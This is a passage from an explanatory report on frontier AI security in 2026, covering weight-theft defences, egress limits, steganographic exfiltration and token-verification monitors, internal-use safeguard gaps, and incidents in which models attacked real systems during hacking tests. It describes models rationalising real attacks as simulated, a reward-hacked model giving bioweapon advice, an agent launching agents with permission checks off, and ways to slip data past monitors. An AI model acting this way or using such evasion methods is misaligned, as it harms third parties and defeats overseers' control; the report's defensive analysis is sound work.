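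Thiergart agrees that SL5, unlike the lower levels, needs AI developers, cloud companies and the government to work together. Her task force had around 40 members in May 2025 and aimed to make SL5 available to US developers within three years. She suggested that governments could offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a given level.

RAND advises companies to finish one level before investing in the next. But a company that needs several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest work early.

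### Progress on Anthropic's security research

Anthropic began two long-term security projects in spring 2026 and set out their goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. One, called "provable inference", is presumably a way to prove what a server is computing. The other is a mock secure research environment, a trial version of a more locked-down place to work.

In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to free resources for more ordinary improvements. It argued that making progress on these sooner would do more for safety, and it aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of them by July 2027. This makes sense if most thieves get in through ordinary weaknesses, but it delays work on the hardest threats.

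After early discussions, Anthropic was also sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In 2025 it had said that it might eventually need to keep weights on such networks, and RAND requires them for SL5. The roadmap calls it plausible that Anthropic's systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Foreign governments would badly want the weights of such a model, and on this schedule the model could exist before Anthropic can isolate its weights.

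### Whom Anthropic's protections leave out

Anthropic designed its current protections to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminals, activists and corporate spies. The February report explicitly leaves out three groups:

- state programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders with continuing access to systems that process weights, or the ability to request temporary access

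The third exclusion is the most surprising, because the people best placed to steal the weights are people who already work with them, and RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees. Some of Anthropic's controls, such as two-party authorization, should still hinder insiders, but the company doesn't claim that these controls are enough to stop them. Its stated protection therefore falls short of SL3, at least against insiders.

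Anthropic has changed its explanation for leaving out state attackers. Its 2025 standard excluded them because the company expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. In February 2026 the company said stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. According to the review of the August report, Anthropic now says no frontier developer can stop them.

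The review adds that Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. New data centres give attackers more places to try, and some of their operators have weaker security. Attackers are also improving faster than defences. Anthropic's success at stopping people from misusing or imitating its models also makes theft more attractive, because the other ways to get the same capabilities become harder.

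### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Habryka published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. He argued that Anthropic had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, which at the time promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Claude was available in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, so Habryka inferred that its weights were in many ordinary data centres. He argued that if a senior executive at Amazon or Google ordered a theft, the company's own spies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, because few data centres had the defences that Anthropic recommended for this situation.

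Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions. He later said that a May 2025 change to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders, answered the criticism. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve it.

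Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about what "insider" meant. Habryka and the people he had consulted took it to mean Anthropic's staff and perhaps its contractors. Karnofsky pointed to a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency that he thought supported a wider meaning, and later explained that he meant people with authorized access to the weights. Habryka answered that most people who can reach the machines in a data centre have no such authorization, so the exclusion wouldn't cover them and the promise would still apply.

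Habryka's reading fits the text better, because the policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope and attached its definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders to that phrase. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic failed to meet the promise, because that depends on whether a cloud company's team could extract the weights. Clinton said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Karnofsky guessed that people who can log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to copy the weights, but he wasn't confident.

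The practical danger may be modest. Habryka himself estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three cloud companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. His main concern was whether the policy meant anything if the company could read it so loosely. Karnofsky said that, at the models' current level, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, whom ordinary good security should stop. That argument, like Google's case for moderate security, depends on nobody more capable stealing the weights and passing them on.

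Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 and dropped the detailed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. The Risk Report that followed still includes corporate spies among the attackers Anthropic's protections should stop. It also keeps almost the same definition of a sophisticated insider, which leaves unclear whether the term covers a technician at a cloud company.

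## Limiting and checking the data that leaves inference servers

A thief who gets past the access controls still has to move the weights off the developer's network. This can take a long time, because the weights are far larger than the answers a server normally sends out. The developer can slow the theft with an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave. The developer can also check outgoing answers for hidden pieces of the model.

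### Why the size of the weights helps the defender

The length of a theft depends on two quantities:

time = compressed size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave unnoticed

Suppose a model has one trillion weights stored at two bytes each, for a total of 2 terabytes. A thief who can send out 1 megabyte per second without anyone noticing would need 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, to steal them all. Compressing the weights tenfold first would cut this to about 2.3 days.

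Customers might hardly notice the same limit. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that an average user receives about ten pages of text, or 30 kilobytes, a day. At that rate, 1 MB per second is enough for about 2.9 million users if requests arrive evenly over the day.

But the limit has to rise with the number of users. A service with 100 million such users would send out 3 TB of text a day, more than the size of the 2 TB model, so a very popular service can't rely on a low limit alone.

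The limit also has to apply to the total data leaving all the servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server could send 1 MB per second, the attacker would have all 2 TB of the weights in 200 seconds, before anyone could respond.

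### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits in May 2025. It considered most of its new security controls ordinary good practice but called this one more unusual. Its systems can block traffic when they detect suspicious bandwidth use. Anthropic expected to tighten the limits until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, even if the thief had otherwise badly compromised its systems. It gave no figure for the limits in place at the time.

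To set the limits, Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and by what route. It says this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

Anthropic also saw the limits as a step towards isolated networks, and by October 2026 it was more optimistic about such networks than it had been in May. It reported that it had built trial environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and that it planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon.

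### How compression shortens a theft

Developers already compress models by storing each weight in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16. They can't easily go much further, because the compressed model has to answer requests quickly and well. A thief can compress the weights further, because she can accept a badly damaged copy if she can repair it later on her own hardware.

Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this could make the file. They divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short shared list. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way. To repair the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the lists and trained them on more text. The table gives results for Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

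| Bits per weight | Reduction in size | Exam score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |

The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training text. A model that started from random weights and received the same training scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

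The exam doesn't capture all of the damage. At 1.15 bits, the repaired model gave the correct next token in ordinary web text about a third less probability, on average, than the original did. A larger model, with 7 billion weights, lost more on the exam. Its score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at sevenfold compression and to 48.5% at about elevenfold. But the researchers repaired it with only a twentieth as much text, so it might have recovered further with more.

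Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that a Llama model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold. But they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. The 14-fold result is much better supported, though it comes from a very small model.

If 14-fold compression worked on the 2 TB model, stealing it at 1 MB per second would take about 40 hours instead of 23 days. The developer would have to lower its limit to about 72 kilobytes per second to restore the original delay. The thief gains less if the developer already stores its weights at 4 bits, because compressing them to 1.15 bits would then shrink them only 3.5-fold.

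### Estimated theft times

Brown and colleagues also modelled a theft from a service like ChatGPT. The thief controls the server but can't carry anything out of the building, and the developer inspects outgoing traffic. The thief therefore hides the weights in answers sent to accounts she controls. The researchers assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 accounts, and answers in which up to a tenth of the data can be hidden material. The table shows how long the theft would take at these upper limits.

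| What an average user receives | Data per user per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 kilobytes | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and an image | 1.5 MB | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The kind of output affects how well an egress limit works even more than compression does. A company that offers video has to allow so much outgoing data that a limit provides little protection. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from the systems that assemble and send images, sound and video. The developer could then apply a low limit to the language model's text alone.

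The theft times with compression apply only if the thief will accept a worse model. Brown and colleagues call 32-fold compression extreme, but report that models compressed this far keep some of their ability. The small Qwen model had already lost about eight points on the exam at 28-fold compression. The researchers also assume that the developer has a fixed 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day. On that assumption, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing a text-only theft from about 0.2% to 83%. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, she would succeed only about 15% of the time, even with compression. The researchers also leave out the computing needed to compress the weights on the compromised servers, which might attract attention.

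### Changing the weights to hinder or trace a theft

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of changing the weights to hinder theft or make it easier to trace. They first trained a model to have less correlated weights, because compression can exploit correlations. This made the weights only 3–10% harder to compress, which is very little compared with a 14-fold reduction.

Their second defence, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers. For example, part of each layer multiplies one set of weights by another, so the developer can alter both sets in ways that cancel out. Pieces that a thief copies on different days then no longer fit together. But the thief can use standard mathematics to convert much of each piece to a common form. In a test on one layer, the researchers easily recovered useful weights. Recovering the whole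 model at once was much harder, so the defence may still delay a thief somewhat.

The third was a forensic watermark, a pattern of small changes to the weights that records when and where a particular copy was made. If the model appears elsewhere, the developer can read the watermark to identify the source of the leak. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. The researchers consider this the most promising of the three, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

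### How ordinary answers can carry hidden data

Even if the developer blocks everything except answers to users, a thief who controls the server can still hide data in those answers, a practice called steganography. At many points in a sentence, more than one word would fit, so the thief could use "large" to stand for 1 and "big" to stand for 0. A partner with an ordinary account could then read off the digits.

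A developer can catch crude attempts to hide stolen weights in text by searching for long strings of numbers, or by using another language model to flag improbable text. But an intruder who encodes the weights by choosing only among likely words produces text that passes both filters.

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking each token (a word or part of a word) that the server outputs instead. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server draws one at random using a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the weights, the seed and the text so far can repeat this process to see which token the server should have chosen.

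In this scheme, the computer that passes messages between users and the model records every request, answer and seed, and the model version. A separate, isolated verification server picks some of these records at random and recomputes the answers with a trusted copy of the model. If a recomputed answer differs too much from the recorded one, the security team investigates. The developer could also hold back each answer until it passes the check, and generate a new one if it fails.

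### Separating hidden data from rounding errors

Even an uncompromised server doesn't always give exactly the same answer to the same request. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips change the order depending on how many requests they are processing at once. These tiny differences can change which token the model outputs when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

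Rinberg and colleagues measured this by sending OpenAI's 4o-mini the same request 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the responses, only one next token appeared. Most of the other points had two. A Llama model on the researchers' own machines was more consistent, with a single next token at 99.8% of points.

The verification server therefore estimates how likely an honest server would be to choose each token, given the seed and normal rounding errors. A token that passes a set threshold counts as safe. A token that fails counts as suspicious if the model ranked it among its top choices (the top eight in the main tests) before the random draw, and dangerous if the model ranked it lower.

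This limits how much data an intruder can hide. She can send no information at a point where the check would accept only one token, and one bit where it would accept two. A choice among eight suspicious tokens carries at most three bits, compared with about 16 bits for a free choice from the full vocabulary.

### The security game and its assumptions

Rinberg and colleagues prove their limits by describing the theft as a game. The intruder receives a seed and a random string of bits that represents the weights. She writes an answer that encodes the string. A checking rule, called the "warden", either flags the answer or lets it through. She wins if the answer gets through and her partner outside recovers every bit.

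The checking rule is secure if it rarely flags honest answers and if no intruder can do much better than guessing. The basic proof uses counting. If the warden would accept only 1,000 different answers to a request, an answer can convey one of at most 1,000 messages, which is about 10 bits. This limit holds however clever the intruder's code is, and even if her partner knows the seed.

The researchers prove a tighter limit when the intruder has little time to search for useful answers and her partner doesn't know the seed. In their tests, about 2% of tokens had more than one acceptable choice. If each of those tokens has two choices, the intruder can send about one bit for every 50 tokens. But she might find requests that produce more of these tokens than usual, which would raise the limit.

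The proofs depend on several conditions:

- The verification server runs the correct code and doesn't leak the weights itself.
- The records match the messages that actually left, and nobody can change them.
- The intruder can't predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- The intruder can't choose the random numbers behind the answers.
- She has no other way to send data, such as varying the delay between words.

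Rinberg and colleagues first allow outside attackers to set the seed for the random numbers, but they warn in an appendix that the protection weakens sharply if an attacker can choose those numbers. They advise developers not to let users set seeds.

### Detection results and cost

Rinberg and colleagues tested the scheme on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 requests from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the amount of data an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of what she could hide without it. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days with the check, instead of about one.

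If the thief could compress the model 14-fold, the 200 days would fall to about two weeks, cancelling much of this gain. However, the estimate assumes she can use all the service's traffic, whereas a real partner would receive only the answers sent to accounts they control.

The false-positive rate is unclear because the paper's abstract gives it as below 0.01, or 1% of honest tokens, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If false positives were independent, over 99% of 500-token answers would contain at least one flagged token at a 1% rate, compared with about 5% at a 0.01% rate.

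The scheme should need much less computing power than running the whole service twice. A server normally generates an answer one token at a time, but the verification server already has the full text and can check every token at once. Rinberg and colleagues say this parallel processing typically handles 3 to 10 times as much text as generation does on the same hardware.

The developer also only needs to check a sample. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, checking about 460 random answers gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance of including at least 100, the developer would need to check about 12,500. These figures make the scheme look affordable, but they weren't measured on a running commercial service.

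### Combining weak evidence from many answers

Rinberg and colleagues left developers to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested one option, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. On all four models they tested, this rule missed the attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. It also raised a false alarm in every series of 250 honest answers.

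The rule failed because the intruder chose only tokens that the model ranked highly, so the classifier labeled them suspicious rather than dangerous. Rounding errors on honest servers occasionally produced low-ranked tokens, which the classifier labeled dangerous.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead look for differences that rounding is unlikely to explain, where the correct token won by a wide margin. They first measure how often honest answers contain such differences. The monitor then keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by a number above 1 when an answer contains one of these differences, and by a number slightly below 1 when it doesn't. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200.

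The researchers set these numbers so that honest traffic doesn't make the score grow on average. The chance that honest traffic ever pushes the score to 200 is then at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in the initial measurements gives a total false-alarm risk of at most 1%. This guarantee holds only if the model, the serving software and the mix of requests stay the same, so the developer may have to repeat the measurements after an update.

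The monitor detected every simulated attack by an intruder without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knew the seed could avoid detection for longer by changing tokens only at near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected her at 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it did not detect her within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

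A leak this slow is a poor way to steal a whole model. At four bytes per token, a terabyte of text a day would carry about 0.95 gigabytes of hidden data. Stealing the 2 TB model would take nearly six years, or about five months with 14-fold compression, even if the thief received every answer the service sent.

Anthropic, where Warr works, has begun to try this approach. In October 2026 it reported a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a particular set of weights, but it hasn't published the prototype's detection rates. It also now adds digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, and these signatures have caught one rare and harmless fault.

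### Thefts that these defences miss

An employee or technician who carries away a storage device bypasses the network, and both Brown's and Rinberg's studies exclude such theft. Physical security matters more as a developer builds its own data centres, which is why Anthropic added it to its security goals in October. Anthropic had largely left it out of its trial environments.

Developers also need some fast connections to move full sets of weights between sites. At 1 MB per second, sending the 2 TB model to one new site would take 23 days, so these transfers need a higher limit or an exemption. A thief who controls one of these connections, or an account with permission to use it, may be able to copy the weights at full speed. Checking the model's answers doesn't help, because the weights aren't sent in them.

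The developer therefore needs separate protection for these transfers. Rinberg and colleagues recommend encrypting models whenever they move between systems, checking their digital signatures before use, and blocking copies to personal storage. Encryption protects the weights in transit, but the receiving site still has to be secure.

An egress limit also fails to protect small secrets, because it works only if the thief needs a lot of data. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup from a less protected system and then needs only the key. At 0.03 bits per token, she could send a typical 256-bit key in about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens, probably before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. The developer can reduce this risk by restricting who can restore backups and by keeping keys in hardware security modules.

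## Risks that arise inside the developer without a release

Someone who can already use a model inside the company doesn't need to steal its weights to cause harm with it. Employees, contractors and outside testers often work with a version that has fewer safeguards than the public one, sometimes months before release. They may misuse it, a test may go wrong, or the model may do something nobody authorized. Weight security does little to prevent this while the weights stay where they are. Deployment mitigations help only if the developer also applies them to internal use and testing.

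Developers have good reasons to switch safeguards off. They learn little from testing a model's hacking skills if classifiers block every attempt to hack, and people who probe a model's biology safeguards have to ask it dangerous questions. The version insiders use is therefore often more dangerous than the public version.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Developers pay many people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use those judgements in training. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where its contractors do this work. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access during that time and generated about 133 million exchanges.

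The cause was a software setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received no warnings, and nobody could find a suspicious exchange without going back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers it worries about. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than just rate fixed answers. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses). The would-be attacker with the science degree might therefore have been able to ask the models his questions as part of a paid job.

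### What the review found

Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people sent during the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same systems, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They saw no clear case of worrying misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

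This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors but weaker about red-teamers. An attacker in a red-teaming job would have asked the same kinds of questions as his colleagues, and staff read only 30 of about 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If five of the flagged transcripts had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects a weapons project to need help over several weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosures, thezvi (2026) objects that a single conversation could help a great deal if a group is stuck on one step. This objection matters most for a group that already has most of the necessary skills, because an amateur would probably get stuck many times.

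Anthropic's previous report, from February, had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. The company now says the risk at that time was "low". It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist. Bug bounties are unlikely to find them, because bounty hunters attack classifiers that are running and have no reason to look for places where none are running.

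### A key to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. This may be the same breach as the April incident described earlier, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access.

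Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day, but the contractors had used the key for weeks before someone outside the company noticed. Anthropic reported that nobody had obtained model weights or customer data. thezvi considers biological misuse unlikely and worries more about distillation, since someone with a key like this can collect the model's answers to train another model.

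### Tests that reached real systems

Other failures involved the models themselves. The July attack on Hugging Face, described earlier, began as a test of OpenAI models' hacking skills. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, notes in a letter to Anthropic that OpenAI had an early warning in late May, when one of its teams saw the models communicating without authorization, but that nobody escalated the finding.

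Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and reported three incidents a week later. In each, a model without its usual cyber safeguards had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests in an environment run by an outside company, which had left internet access open by mistake. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

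According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a wider search brought the count to four, all in tests built by the same partner. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public collection. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems.

The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. The security-blog review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the models acted against real targets in ten of the runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are hard to compare without knowing how many runs each model had. In the most serious case, a model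 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project after mistaking it for its target.

### Why the models attacked real targets

The Next Web describes Anthropic's four incidents as a problem with the supply of evaluations rather than four independent model failures. That explanation fits well, because one partner built all the tests. It doesn't explain the British results, where the internet access was intentional, or the OpenAI incident, where the models broke out of a sealed environment.

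Anthropic blames a security failure combined with two flaws in the models. The first is motivated reasoning. The models were told in the test instructions that their surroundings were simulated, and they may have interpreted later evidence of the real internet to fit that belief. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Casar, Mythos 5 recognised that uploading the package would be a real attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The second flaw is recklessness, or a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

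Anthropic also acknowledges that the tests were misleading. Claude was told that it had no internet access when it did, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website. The company is still investigating how much the models understood, partly by rerunning the tests with small changes to see which details affect the models' behaviour.

The recklessness may come partly from training. Much of a modern model's training takes place in simulated tasks that reward success, and a badly designed task may reward cheating instead. To see how this affects a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 of its own tasks that models could cheat on. It then tested the model in simulated versions of the summer's incidents, in which another model made up the result of each action. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. In other simulations, it gave advice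 on making biological weapons because a grader seemed likely to reward it.

The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents, but weaker evidence about what caused them, because Anthropic had already removed many flawed tasks from its normal training. The company suspects the remaining flawed tasks contributed but doesn't consider them the only cause.

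These incidents also differ from ordinary misuse because nobody asked the models to harm anyone. A classifier that looks for dangerous requests might well approve a legitimate hacking exercise. To stop the attacks, a safeguard also has to check what the model does, including which computers it contacts.

### New safeguards for tests and training

Before the incidents, Anthropic had relied mostly on one layer of protection, a correctly configured test environment. Afterwards it paused outside parties' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person.

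Anthropic also moved its riskiest hacking tests into stronger isolation and asked its models to look for ways out. When it reviewed recent internal tests, it found that models had exploited several configuration mistakes, but no model had compromised a system outside the test environment.

The company now applies similar measures to training. It paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks while it built another version of the classifier. This version needed a different design because a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor. By 31 August most training had resumed, though some high-risk tasks were still on hold pending a manual review or a better classifier.

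Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to follow a list of practices:

- Run the model without internet access by default, and check this before every test.
- Let the model look for weaknesses in the test environment first, under close supervision.
- Make sure the task is possible, because models often look for other routes when it isn't.
- State what the model may and may not do as instructions, rather than as claims about its surroundings.
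- Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stop the test if it goes out of bounds.

These practices address the known causes of the incidents fairly directly. But the ban on internet access has exceptions, because some evaluations need it. In those cases, Anthropic and the tester have to judge whether they can reliably stop a model that goes too far.

Casar was not satisfied with Anthropic's answers. He wrote that the company had not told Congress how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized environments in the past year, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic had said that its normal safeguards would have prevented the three incidents. Casar pointed out that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs, which Anthropic had not released.

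### Monitoring agents inside the company

Models can also cause trouble in ordinary work. Anthropic's employees use AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on computers that hold sensitive material. In one case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of those agents deleted a large number of other jobs.

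Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover this employee's use of AI, so the company learned about the agents only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have kept the permission checks on.

The August report also describes how much internal traffic Anthropic monitors. Two language models check the traffic afterwards for sabotage, deception and attempts to weaken security.

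| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | All |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Potentially consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If the monitor samples actions independently at a 25% rate, it has a 94% chance of sampling at least one of ten harmful actions. At a 0.2% rate, it has only an 18% chance of sampling at least one of a hundred. The security-blog review reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating all occurred in the kind of traffic sampled at 0.2%.

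The monitoring also loses some cases after detecting them. A second stage of software reduces false alarms about 185-fold, so researchers only have to read around 50 cases a week. But thezvi notes that in two sets of tests this stage also discarded most of the genuine cases. If the losses are random, repeated misbehaviour should still be caught, but a model that could predict which cases the software discards would be much harder to catch.

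Anthropic says some of the gaps in its monitoring are predictable in principle, and that there are simple ways to disable it. It withheld the details from the public report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, though none as serious as those Anthropic already knew about. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

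The monitors also depend on models writing down their real reasoning. If a developer grades that reasoning during training, a model may learn to write whatever gets a good grade. Anthropic tries not to grade reasoning but has repeatedly found that it was doing so by accident. The mistake affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to thezvi, Anthropic believes the mistake made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

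### Models that copy themselves or run in secret

An agent with access to company systems could also try to escape the developer's control permanently. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a guide to the August report, lists eight ways Anthropic thinks a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Two of them concern control over the model itself: self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to outside computers and runs there, and rogue internal deployment, in which it runs secretly on the developer's own machines.

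Weight security can help against self-exfiltration because many of its controls work the same way whether the thief is a person or a program. An egress limit slows both, and two-party authorization requires a human to approve access. But an agent that works on the systems that hold weights resembles an insider with continuing access, and Anthropic explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its current protections are meant to stop. Such an agent may also be much better than most employees at finding software flaws.

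Egress limits do not stop a rogue internal deployment, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. The developer would have to detect an unauthorized model running on its own chips. To do this, it could restrict who may start jobs and record what every machine is doing.

Anthropic's case that these risks are small rests mainly on the claim that its models can't yet deceive its oversight effectively. It also argues that a misaligned model would probably try to do harm many times, that monitors would catch some of the attempts, and that the company could then fix the problem. If monitors catch half of all attempts, a model that tries five times has about a 97% chance of being caught at least once.

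This works for sabotage that Anthropic can undo, but much less well for self-exfiltration. In the same example, the first attempt has a 50% chance of escaping notice, and one success may be enough. Anthropic therefore applies the repeated-attempts argument only to reversible harm. It argues separately that it would detect a self-exfiltration or rogue deployment in time to limit the damage. thezvi doubts that Anthropic can do so reliably, and sees no reason to think the escape of Anthropic's best internal model would turn out well.

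The published accounts of the 2026 incidents describe models attacking outside systems, but none describes a model copying its own weights. In his letter, Casar mentions that an Anthropic model tried to obtain funds, and he asks how close it came to succeeding. An escaped model would need money or stolen computers to keep running, but nothing in the letter indicates that the model sought funds for that purpose.

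In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It said that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that the summer's incidents had made it less certain. thezvi would have chosen "medium".

The company also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked whether the draft report was faithful to them. Mythos 5 judged it largely candid, but called one section more reassuring than the evidence justified and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. It also noted that a model has a conflict of interest when reviewing a report on the dangers of models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, had the power to request an outside review of the report but didn't use it.

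### Rules for internal use at three developers

Frontier frameworks differ considerably in how they treat a model that has not been released.

| Developer | Rule for models before or without release | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Deployment mitigations for high-risk internal use, if the model could greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control | Mitigations against misuse apply only to external deployment |
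| OpenAI | Safeguards during development for models at its Critical level | The company has to recognise that a model may have reached this level |
| Anthropic | Recommends that even insiders with the most access should not be able to use a model to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this alone |

Google relies on background checks and access restrictions to prevent insider misuse. How well this works depends on who counts as an insider. Google's employees may well be checked carefully, but Anthropic's experience suggests that checks on contractors can be much weaker. Google does recommend extra security for dangerous models, including dedicated teams for insider risks and identity checks for people with sensitive access.

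For models that might undermine human control, Google periodically assesses misalignment risk, including from high-risk internal use. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, a governance body must approve high-risk internal deployment in advance, based partly on a structured argument that the deployment is safe.

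Both rules exempt "further development" from the requirement for deployment mitigations. Testing an unreleased model's hacking skills seems to fall under this exemption or close to it. Google's framework might therefore not require deployment mitigations for a test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, although its security requirements would still apply and Google says it may do more than the framework requires.

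OpenAI's rule explicitly covers development, so it comes closer to addressing the summer's incidents. But a company often learns how dangerous a model is by testing it with reduced safeguards. If the required safeguards begin only after the results arrive, the tests have less protection. OpenAI can avoid this by treating a model as Critical on preliminary evidence, as it considered doing with Astra.

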